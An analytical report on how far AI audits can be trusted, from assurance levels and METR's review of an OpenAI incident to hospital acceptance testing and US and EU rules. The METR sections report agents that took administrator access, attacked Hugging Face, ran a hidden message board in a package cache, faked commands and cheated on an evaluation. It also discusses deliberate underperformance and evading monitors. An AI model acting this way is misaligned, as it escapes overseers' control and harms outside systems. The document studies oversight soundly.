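Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable models, so that readers can tell how much an auditor took on trust. Auditors at each level get everything available at the level below, plus more.

| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them |
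| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the model's internals; samples of training and testing logs; safety documents; staff in several departments | That the areas they sampled are typical, and that the company isn't actively deceiving them |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, decisions and relevant staff | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent |
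| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Computing hardware and physical sites, at short notice | That nobody has an entirely new way to evade the checks |

Auditors' methods change with their access. At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests for dangerous abilities, make limited attempts to get past the safeguards, and review the documents they receive. At AAL-2, they also repeat a sample of the company's internal evaluations, confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use, and compare written policies with what staff describe. AAL-3 auditors follow training runs and releases as they happen. At AAL-4, several teams work separately, attack the verification tools themselves, and destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering.

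In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples, but concede that some other industries would not call such limited work an audit. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of 2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They were much less certain about AAL-3 and AAL-4, which they thought might become feasible in early and late 2027, respectively, with significant investment soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

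By rough estimates, an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the higher levels. A single hospital will therefore mostly read audits that somebody else commissioned. If an audit is at AAL-1, the hospital should assume that the auditors largely believed what the company told them.

### Why auditors catch mistakes more easily than deception

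A careless developer doesn't know where its mistakes are, so it can't steer an auditor away from them. Suppose a developer has released 50 updates and forgot the required safety check on five of them. An auditor who examines 20 release records at random has a 93% chance of seeing at least one of the five. If the developer knows which five are bad, it can reduce that chance to zero by choosing the 20 records itself or by leaving the five off the list that the auditor samples from.

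This is why Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the two lower levels to find errors but doubt that they would find fraud. An AAL-2 auditor can catch sloppy safety work and, by repeating some of the evaluations, can often catch a company that published only its favourable results. But a company could still hide a whole training run or system, because the auditor would not know to ask about it.

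To find hidden systems, auditors need a record that the company can't easily leave things out of. One option is compute accounting, which tracks what a company's computing hardware was doing and when. A large secret training run would use a lot of computing power, so it should appear as a gap in the accounts. AAL-3 depends on such a record. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, auditors will probably have to take the company's word for how it used its hardware. Brundage and colleagues think a very sceptical reader would not rely even on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes are extremely high, because the company might have tampered with the monitoring.

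### Four errors of scope

An auditor can be right about everything it examined and still mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating one part of a company's work as if it stood for the whole. They describe four ways this happens, three of which could easily affect the hospital.

- The auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved system. A vendor might have its main product audited and then sell the hospital a cheaper version that runs on a smaller model.
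- The configuration changes. The auditor tests a drafting system that reads each patient's full record, and a month later the vendor limits it to the most recent 50 pages to save money. The model is the same, but the product now misses medicines that appear only in older pages.
- Safe parts combine unsafely. One component finds every medicine in the record, and another writes an accurate letter from whatever list it receives. Both pass their tests, but the software between them passes on only the first 20 medicines, so the letter leaves out the twenty-first.
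- The company secures its product but not the model behind it. Customers may have to log in and get past filters, while the files that contain the model sit on a poorly protected server. A thief who copies those files can run the model without any filters. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier AI companies have already lost research secrets to theft.

In the first three cases, the hospital would be misled even if the vendor told the truth throughout. AAL-1 auditors knowingly accept several of these risks. AAL-2 auditors rule out some configuration changes by checking that the tested model matches the deployed one, but an update after the audit can make the two differ. The hospital can partly protect itself by asking the vendor to confirm in writing that the audited configuration is the one on sale, but it would still be relying on the vendor's word.

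### What METR inspected at OpenAI

METR's report on the Hugging Face attack is unusually easy to analyse in this way because it carefully records who said what. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days between July 29 and August 16, 2026. Their two main sources were a copy of the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. The agents had set up the message board without permission in the cache of Artifactory, the software from which OpenAI's agents install packages.

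| Subject | What METR examined | What OpenAI told METR |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' messages | About 1.2 million entries from the main board | The board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that agents sent through Artifactory |
| Agents' actions | The transcripts, in which METR saw no sign of redaction | The transcripts were unredacted |
| Events before July 7 | One transcript | June 26 was the first time an agent gained administrator access, and METR was missing no critical steps from the following days |
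| Models involved | Evidence that about 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased model and most of the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol | The unreleased model was for research and not intended for production |

Outside evidence supports some of OpenAI's statements. OpenAI said the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on July 13. Hugging Face reports that it cut off access that day, and the transcripts show agents losing their access. No such evidence supports the claim about June 26, and METR notes that checking it was out of scope.

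OpenAI also set the dates that METR could investigate, and the two organisations agreed on seven questions. At OpenAI's request, one of these was whether the evaluation itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. METR answered that it had. The evaluation's creators estimated that about 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to attack in the intended way, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat. But how the behaviour had arisen in training was out of scope. Readers therefore have outside evidence about the faulty test but none about the training, which could make the test seem to explain more of the behaviour than it did.

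The scope also left out the security of OpenAI's own systems. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, OpenAI acknowledges that its models compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure. METR had not seen that account and did not check its claims. OpenAI used METR's findings in writing it, so the two reports are not independent.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information and limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR, which saw the full text, states at the top of its report that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can therefore rely on METR rather than OpenAI for that assurance.

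According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved in such incidents, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, so that the investigation is thorough. At OpenAI, METR spoke to nine researchers in some depth and eventually received nearly complete transcripts. It couldn't run the unreleased model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted, so it couldn't test what those agents would have done in other circumstances.

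### How METR checked that it had the whole record

On its first visit, METR received about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. It asked for more and got another 200 or so, along with the full copy of the message board. METR then wrote in a draft report that it could not draw confident conclusions, partly because it didn't know how complete the data were.

During its second visit, METR checked how complete its transcripts were by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, but METR could find out who wrote only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that METR's transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. A report based on those transcripts could have been accurate about every agent it described and still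 have missed most of what happened.

OpenAI invited the investigators back and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time it selected them with a simple text search for the board's address, a rule that METR could understand and assess. METR sampled another 100 messages and traced 99 of them to agents in its transcripts. By the usual calculation, the true share is probably between about 95% and nearly 100%. METR also discovered the faked commands in the transcripts on this third visit, thanks to both a new search and the new data.

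Auditors could use the same method wherever a company supplies two records of the same events, by sampling from one and looking for matches in the other. The hospital's outside auditors could have drawn 100 letters at random from a customer's files and checked how many were in the vendor's list of drafts. However, both of METR's records came from OpenAI, and METR had no direct access to the underlying systems. If OpenAI had removed an agent from both records, the tracing exercise would not have revealed it. METR found no evidence that this had happened.

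### The assurances behind the GPT-5 evaluation

METR relied on OpenAI's word in a different way when it evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) states that OpenAI's answers to a new "assurance checklist" increased METR's confidence that its capability measurements and monitoring results were not misleading. An AI system's review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

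Reading a model's reasoning is a poor way to catch deliberate underperformance if the developer has trained the model to write harmless-looking reasoning, and the transcripts alone might not reveal that training. Asking the developer may have been the only practical way for METR to find out at the time.

Lucas Sato, who answered questions about the evaluation on the forum LessWrong, said that METR had redacted the checklist's specific language, but that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions. That may well be right, but without the wording, readers can't tell how precise OpenAI's answers were. For example, "We did not train on the model's reasoning" is a very different assurance from "we are not aware of training that would make the reasoning misleading."

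For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI again answered questions, this time from a METR pilot project on risk reports. It also gave METR a version of the model without its usual safeguards. METR's post needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team, which METR discloses at the top. A reader should treat the measurements as METR's work and the answers as OpenAI's, and remember that OpenAI may have chosen what the post leaves out.

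The incident report gives readers more information for judging OpenAI's claims than the GPT-5 checklist does, because METR usually states what OpenAI attested to and whether METR found any evidence supporting it.

### Why developers limit access

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sets out the practices of its members, which are AI developers. It describes three purposes for outside assessments: confirming the developer's own assessment, testing its claims by other methods, and supplying expertise or staff the developer lacks. The Forum sees outside assessments as a complement to internal safety work, not a replacement, and says developers decide when to bring assessors in and how deeply to involve them.

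The Forum accepts that repeating a developer's tests often reveals real problems, such as errors in the original software or results that depend on small changes in wording. But repeating them in full takes a lot of time and computing power. It may also expose sensitive information or trade secrets, or require infrastructure that the company can't share securely. Models' outputs vary from run to run, so even a perfect repetition may give a different score. The Forum adds that few outside organisations can yet do this work rigorously and securely.

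These are reasonable concerns, especially when the information could help someone steal a model or build a weapon. But the developer decides when they apply. When an auditor only confirms the developer's assessment, the developer has also chosen the tests. An auditor who reviews the design of those tests without running them will miss mistakes made in running them, as the Forum acknowledges.

Brundage and colleagues suggest letting auditors see confidential material without taking it away. An auditor could work on the company's premises or on a monitored device, or a small team could read the most sensitive material and report only its conclusions. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both the company's model and the evaluator's tests, though only with small systems that were not in production. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage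 and colleagues think auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated auditors by training small neural networks to perform three tasks. They varied each network's size, the number of queries it could make, and how much of a model's internal activity it had access to.

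When the simulated auditors measured how differently a model treated two groups of people, more queries and larger networks helped more than seeing the model's internals. Access to the internals was decisive when they had to detect a developer that cheated by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The early layers helped most, probably because they keep the most information about the input the model actually received. To detect lies by language models, the auditors needed to see one internal layer, but further layers were not crucial.

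The models in the first two jobs were small classifiers, so the results may not hold for a system like GPT-6 Astra. Goyal and colleagues also point out that better auditing methods might achieve more with the same resources. Still, the results suggest that the hospital would gain more from running the drafting system on thousands of its own records than from inspecting the model's internals. Counting missing medicines is more like measuring unequal treatment than like detecting a developer that fakes its answers. An auditor who suspects such faking has a much stronger case for deep access.

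### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's plan to let outside evaluators work inside the company comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the same arrangement for AI companies generally. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had pledged to match Anthropic's commitment.

Embedded evaluators could remove some of the problems METR had at OpenAI. METR's staff could study the data only while they were on the premises. According to a footnote, they added one anecdote after they had left, so they couldn't confirm which agent had given an order. Evaluators who stayed could go back and check. They could also watch a training run from the beginning, without depending on what the company chose to keep or hand over after an incident.

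But the company would still control the building, the computers and the records. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* argues that evaluators need three things: freedom to judge and publish, the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and enough continuity to keep working. It examined 12 African evaluation projects and found that those that designed their own tests but did not control the necessary computing, data or models never achieved more than partial independence. Embedded evaluators would probably be in a similar position. Goyal and colleagues describe a trade-off between a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access and many outside auditors with less access and more independence.

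Participation is also largely voluntary, and OpenAI could have chosen not to invite any outsiders. Goyal and colleagues note that even the Hugging Face attack did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, whose definition of a critical safety incident covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

The weight of an embedded evaluator's report therefore depends on the terms of the arrangement. Readers need to know whether the evaluators can choose what to examine, search records without asking, and publish without the company's approval. They also need to know whether employees can speak to the evaluators without risking their jobs, since staff may be the only people who know about a system missing from the records. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected whistleblower channels for this purpose. If the company can end the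 arrangement at any time, evaluators have a reason to soften their criticism, as METR admitted of its own drafting in August.

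## What deployers may take from vendors and what they must check

The hospital is unlikely to have an evaluator inside the company that built its drafting system. It has whatever the vendor sends, its own patients' records, and pharmacists who can read them. For some kinds of AI, lawmakers and regulators have already decided which facts a deployer may accept from a vendor and which tasks it must do itself.

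### The EU's division of duties

The EU's AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 13* sets out what the provider of a high-risk system must tell deployers, and its *Article 26* sets out what deployers must do.

| The provider supplies | The deployer must |
|---|---|
| The intended purpose and instructions for use | Use the system according to the instructions |
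| The accuracy to expect, the metric behind it, and known circumstances that could change it | Monitor the system, and suspend it and report if it may present a serious risk |
| Measures for human oversight | Assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it |
| Specifications for input data, when appropriate | Ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative |
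| A description of how to collect and read the logs, where relevant | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Under these rules, the drafting system's vendor would have to explain what it means by "clinical accuracy" and mention scanned letters if it knew they caused errors. But the Act doesn't specify which metric the vendor must use, so the hospital might still never learn how often the system omits a medicine.

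Article 26 does not require a deployer to measure accuracy before first use. The deployer must suspend the system only if it has reason to think there is a risk, and a hospital that never compares drafts with records will seldom have such a reason.

Public bodies and private providers of public services must also assess how certain high-risk systems will affect people's fundamental rights. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that a deployer may rely on the provider's existing impact assessment "in similar cases". The article does not define "similar". The assessment must describe the deployer's own processes and the people likely to be affected, which a provider could only guess at.

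These duties do not apply yet. An amending law postponed them, and it has been in force since July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Medical devices belong to the second group, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. Software that only drafts letters may not count as a medical device, in which case Article 26 might never apply to the hospital's use of it.

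Deployers should be able to show evidence of how they use, monitor and log each AI system, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written by a consultant who helps deployers prepare for the Act. The article lists "That is the vendor's job" as a common misconception.

### Borrowing other employers' data in New York

Under Local Law 144, which created New York City's bias audits of hiring tools, an employer can rely on an audit for only a year, and must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects or highly scores people of each sex and each race or ethnicity, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio.

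The vendor can arrange the audit. In an example in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an employer asks its vendor for an audit, and the vendor gives an auditor data collected from several employers. An employer may rely on an audit that uses other employers' data only if it has never used the tool or has also given the auditor its own data. An audit may use invented test data only when there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit.

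This rule is sensible because other people's results may be the best evidence before first use, but after that the deployer has better evidence and must contribute it. Its weakness is that it doesn't require separate results for each employer. Suppose ten employers each assess 100 men and 100 women. The tool selects half of each group at nine of them, but 60 men and 30 women at the tenth, an impact ratio of 0.5. The pooled figures are 510 men and 480 women out of 1,000 each, a ratio of 0.94, and the rule lets the tenth employer publish that ratio.

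The rule also sets no minimum ratio. One of its examples includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, based on 12 people, and the employer in that example would still have completed the required audit. The law requires employers to measure and disclose bias, but how much bias is too much depends on other discrimination laws.

### How Local Law 144 has worked

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a study that looked for these disclosures from 267 employers and found 14 audit reports and 12 notices. A study led by Gerchick (2025) gathered every public audit it could find up to early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. It found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

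An employer with no published audit may still be complying with the law, because the law defines covered tools narrowly. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can say that its recruiters weigh the score equally with an interview, which would put the tool outside the law, and outsiders can hardly check whether that is true.

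Most of the audits in the Consumer Reports study met federal regulators' rule of thumb for bias. The researchers suspected that employers were publishing good results and withholding bad ones, since lawyers might consider it less risky to break Local Law 144 than to give evidence of discrimination to someone who could sue. If the researchers are right, a published audit with good results is weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

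The state's Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that his staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city's department had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's reviews. The department had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to an announcement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Applicants who don't know that software screened them have no reason to complain, so an enforcer that waits for complaints will mostly miss the employers that disclose the least.

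Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. Until enforcement improves, an employer shouldn't take the lack of a complaint from the city as a sign that its vendor's audit was adequate.

### What American bank regulators expect

Banks have a longer history of buying models they can't fully inspect, such as credit scores. The main American guidance was SR 11-7, a 2011 letter from the Federal Reserve, until three bank regulators replaced it on April 17, 2026. The new guidance appears in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

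The new guidance accepts that a vendor may keep its code, data and methods secret, but sound practice is still for the bank or an outsider to validate the product. The bank should understand the model's design, development data and performance, then keep comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. The bank is well placed to make that comparison because it knows which of its borrowers defaulted, even if the vendor reveals nothing.

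Validation generally comes before first use. A bank that urgently needs a model before then can limit its uses or monitor it more closely. The guidance also warns that a sound model can be risky if the bank misapplies it, so a vendor's proof that its model is sound would not be enough.

This is closer to what the hospital needs than the AI Act, but it is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and has little force. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that it also streamlines regulators' expectations for how banks validate vendors' models.

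It excludes generative AI, so it wouldn't cover a bank's version of the hospital's drafting system. Banks therefore currently have more official advice on checking a vendor's credit score than its chatbot. The regulators explain that generative models are new and changing quickly, and they expect each bank to work out suitable controls from its existing practices. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces a forthcoming request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative models.

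### Accuracy claims that met an outside test

In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission announced a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing on general content found it 53% accurate. The FTC alleged that the model behind the tool had been trained only to classify academic writing, although Workado claimed to have trained it on a much wider range of material. The final order, issued in August 2025, bars Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence. Workado settled, so no court ruled on the facts. If the complaint is right, the tool might have worked reasonably well for checking student essays but would have been about as accurate as guessing on blog posts.

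The Texas case is closer to the hospital's situation. Pieces Technologies sold software that summarised patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's Attorney General alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate, and settled with it in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. Under the settlement, whenever Pieces advertises such a figure in the next five years, it must explain what the figure means and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor substantiate its claims.

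The state's announcement gave no error rate of its own, so the public still doesn't know whether the claim was wrong, or by how much. But the claim would have been very hard to support. Even if it found no severe errors, Pieces would have needed to check about 300,000 summaries to show with 95% confidence that the severe error rate was below one in 100,000. A buyer could have learned a lot by asking how many summaries someone had checked.

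The best-documented case is older and didn't involve a regulator. Epic, whose records software is used in many American hospitals, supplied a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine and measured how often it scored a patient with sepsis higher than one without. Guessing would get this right 50% of the time. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the study found 63%. At the alert threshold tested, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

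Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model, as hospitals are supposed to do before using it. That may be a fair criticism of the study, but Epic was also admitting that the model did not have its published accuracy as delivered. In October 2022, the news site STAT reported that Epic had revised the model and now recommended training it on each hospital's own data before use.

In a later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) got a figure of 87% when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to roughly chance for those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have been picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. The data came from the original version of the model,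 so they don't show how well the revised one works.

### A local acceptance test

The hospital can run its own test before it signs, and it should first write down what would count as failing. It already has its limit of one bad draft in 200. Before anyone sees a score, the purchasing committee should also decide how many drafts to test, how many failures to accept and who will settle disputed cases.

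Setting these after the test is dangerous because failures are easy to explain away. Suppose the hospital plans to test 598 drafts and accept the product only if none fail. A product with twice the permitted failure rate would have about a 0.25% chance of passing. If the committee would excuse up to three failures as minor after seeing the results, that chance rises to about 15%.

*MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026) proposes a record for this kind of decision and applies it to AI tools in criminal justice. A team scores a system on several dimensions and releases it only if the overall score and the score on every dimension clear their thresholds. With a threshold on the average alone, the hospital could accept a system that left out medicines because its prose was accurate and elegant. The paper also treats stopping without release as a legitimate outcome. The hospital should agree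 to that in advance too, because stopping will be harder once someone has promised the wards new software.

Besides setting a threshold, the hospital needs to compare the product with its doctors, who also leave things out. Pharmacists should therefore check the doctors' own letters for a sample of the same patients. If doctors omit a medicine change in one letter in 30, a product that does so in one draft in 150 would exceed the hospital's limit but still be an improvement.

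Next, the hospital has to test version 3.2 as the wards will use it, connected to the hospital's own records system and with the same settings and page limits. Old cases are convenient for testing, but they can create a problem like the one in the sepsis study. If a patient's record already includes the doctor's discharge letter, the system can copy the medicines from it. The hospital should therefore give the system only what was in the record at the moment of discharge.

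The hospital should draw the cases at random from its own list of recent discharges. Two pharmacists then compare each draft with the record, without seeing the vendor's scores or each other's marks.

A clean result proves less than people tend to expect. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance that 300 randomly chosen drafts all pass is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is therefore

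$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099,$$

or about 1%. With no failures in 300 representative cases, the hospital can say with 95% confidence only that the product fails less than about once in 100 drafts, and its limit is half that. A product exactly at the limit would get through 300 drafts without a failure 22% of the time.

To rule out a failure rate above one in 200, the hospital needs 598 drafts with no failures. But good products can also fail a test this strict, as the last column shows for a product with a fifth of the allowed failure rate.

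| Drafts checked | Failures allowed | Chance that a product failing once in 1,000 drafts passes |
|---|---|---|
| 598 | 0 | 55% |
| 947 | 1 | 76% |
| 1,258 | 2 | 87% |

A product exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each of the three tests. The larger tests mainly make the hospital less likely to reject good software.

These figures assume that the pharmacists catch every failure. If they catch 90%, the first test rules out only rates above about 0.56%. The figures are also averages across all patients. If 5% of the records include scanned letters, about 30 of the 598 drafts will be based on such records, and finding no failures in those 30 is compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5% for records of this kind. Since the system's self-report lists scans as a weakness, the hospital should either test extra scanned cases separately or keep all records with scans out of the system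 at first.

The result applies only to version 3.2. Staff won't read 598 drafts after every minor update, so the hospital needs a quicker routine. It could rerun the cases that earlier versions failed, add some new ones in case the vendor has fixed only those, and repeat the full test only when the underlying model changes. It could also read 50 random drafts a month. If an update raised the failure rate to 5%, a month's sample would have a 92% chance of containing at least one failure. If the rate rose only to 1%, the chance would be 39%, so a small deterioration could easily go unnoticed for months.

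### When the deployer is too small to test

At ten minutes a draft, one pharmacist would need about 100 hours to review 598 drafts, and a second reader would double the total. A clinic that discharges 20 patients a week would need more than six months to collect that many new cases. A reader could reasonably object that this advice suits large teaching hospitals, and that everyone else will have to trust the vendor.

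The objection holds for rare failures, but bad products can fail often. A deployer can check thirty drafts in an afternoon, and if the product fails on one draft in ten, the check will find at least one failure 96% of the time. Such a test can't show that a product is good enough, but it might have kept some buyers from choosing a tool that worked on essays and failed on blog posts.

For the rarer failures, ten small hospitals could share the largest test in the table by reading only 126 drafts each, which would take a single reader at each hospital about 21 hours. They would have the same averaging problem as the New York employers. Suppose nine of them have a failure rate of one in 1,000, and the tenth, which scans a lot of its records, has a rate of one in 50. The product would pass the pooled test about 29% of the time. But the tenth hospital would have a 92% chance of seeing at least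 one failure among its own 126 drafts, so each hospital should look at its own results and test further if it finds a failure.

Contracts can cover part of what testing can't. A hospital can require the vendor to define its accuracy figure, much as Texas required of Pieces, and to share the results for every draft tested. It can also ask for notice before each update, the option to stay on the old version for a while, and the right to leave if the failure rate exceeds an agreed limit. That limit works only if someone counts the failures, and a refund doesn't undo the harm to a patient who went home without a blood thinner. A small clinic may not have the bargaining power to get these terms alone, though a purchasing group might.

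I think the most convincing reply is that a small hospital can rely on the product less. It could let the system draft the account of the patient's stay and have its pharmacy software fill in the medicines. Or it could keep the full draft and require a doctor to check the medicines against the record before the letter goes out. If those checks catch 80% of the failures, the letters will meet the limit even if one in 40 drafts fails. A test of 119 drafts with no failures is enough to show that the drafts fail no more often than that.

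But someone has to measure the 80%. If the hospital planted 50 omissions and its doctors caught 40, the true figure could be as low as about 66%, so it would be safer to test around 200 drafts. Doctors will also probably check less carefully after seeing a few hundred good drafts, so the hospital would have to plant more omissions later, without telling them when.

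## Whether a list of trusted sources can capture the relevant distinctions

A small clinic that can't test a drafting system itself might reasonably ask for a list of auditors it can trust, such as a register, an accreditation scheme or a rating. Somebody vets the sources once so that the list's users don't have to. How much checking the clinic can then skip depends on what was approved.

### What a list can approve

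| What the list approves | Example | What the clinic still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| An organisation | A state register of AI auditors | Whether the firm is any good at finding missing medicines |
| A method | A set of standard tests that a regulator accepts | Whether the vendor ran the test properly |
| A laboratory, for named tests | A laboratory approved to measure lead in drinking water | Whether the named test answers the clinic's question |
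| A single report | A security certificate for one version of a product | Whether the clinic will use the same version in the same way |

An approved organisation may be several steps away from the product. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from 2025, sets requirements for firms that certify AI management systems, meaning companies' policies and procedures for developing and using AI. Another standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes what a management system should contain. An accreditation body approves the certification firm, the firm certifies the vendor's procedures, and the vendor follows those procedures when it builds the drafting system. Even if every step goes well, the system could still leave out blood thinners. The certificate is decent evidence that the vendor has a process for recording and reviewing errors, but it doesn't include an error rate.

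Other proposals would approve AI assessors more directly. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme for auditors of frontier AI companies. Such a scheme would be more informative if it listed the highest assurance level at which each auditor had shown it could work, because a firm that can test a model through an API may not know how to look for a secret training run. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a body to accredit and fund evaluators. It argues that safety claims still rely entirely on the company's own evaluations or on assessors the company selected. "Entirely" is too strong, since METR has evaluated some models without the developers' involvement, but the description fits most of the hospital's file.

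### California's register and its verifiers

California enacted two laws on AI auditors on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 creates a register of auditors, and SB 813 lets the state designate some auditors as having special expertise. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must open the register by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law.

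To register, an auditor files its business details, the California laws under which it audits, any certifications it holds, and a description of its services in no more than 500 words. It also files its standard operating procedure, which must name the standards it applies and give the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The law doesn't require the auditor to take an exam or find planted faults, so the register will show who has filed the paperwork and accepted the rules, but not who is good at the job. The agency must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

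The rules are fairly demanding. A registered auditor can't audit its own work, and its staff can't look for a job with a company while they are auditing it. A former employee of the company who had a major role in the audited work must wait 12 months before joining the audit. The auditor's report must describe its limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor didn't assess and any important gaps in access or evidence.

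That last requirement may be the most useful part of the law for a deployer. The report can record that an auditor saw only 200 drafts and that the vendor picked them, which a register entry can't. But the law requires the auditor to give the report to the audited company, not to publish it, so the hospital would have to ask the vendor for a copy.

Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on reporting and independence by following their own profession's standards. This is sensible, since accountants have long experience with conflicts of interest and record-keeping. But like the other credentials Goldman discusses, an accounting license is evidence only of what the examiners tested, which did not include the ability to evaluate AI.

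Under SB 813, the agency will designate auditors called independent verification organisations (IVOs). According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks and choose suitable metrics, has enough technical experts, and is independent of the companies it assesses. Applicants also submit the benchmarks and methods they plan to use, so the agency can judge the methods along with the organisation. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from a company it assesses, but not on terms that depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing IVOs and consider grounds such as false statements in audit reports and cybersecurity lapses.

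Earlier drafts, which CalMatters also reproduces, would have made certification much more valuable. Under one draft, a developer sued over harm caused by an AI model could defend itself by showing that an approved organisation had certified the model. A later draft weakened this defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit.

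SB 813 also states that it doesn't require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo a covered audit to develop or use AI in California. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* could easily give the opposite impression. The laws mostly set rules for auditors, and companies can decline an audit unless another law requires one.

Neither law is likely to help the hospital much with its main question. Counting missing medicines tests a product's output. It probably isn't an audit of internal controls needed for compliance with state law, in which case a firm could sell the test without registering.

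### What the state's experts recommended

Governor Gavin Newsom soon shortened the timetable. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that a September executive order gives the agency until May 1, 2027 to publish the criteria for IVOs and until December 1, 2027 to complete key work on the register. In the order, Newsom also asked for recommendations on stronger rules.

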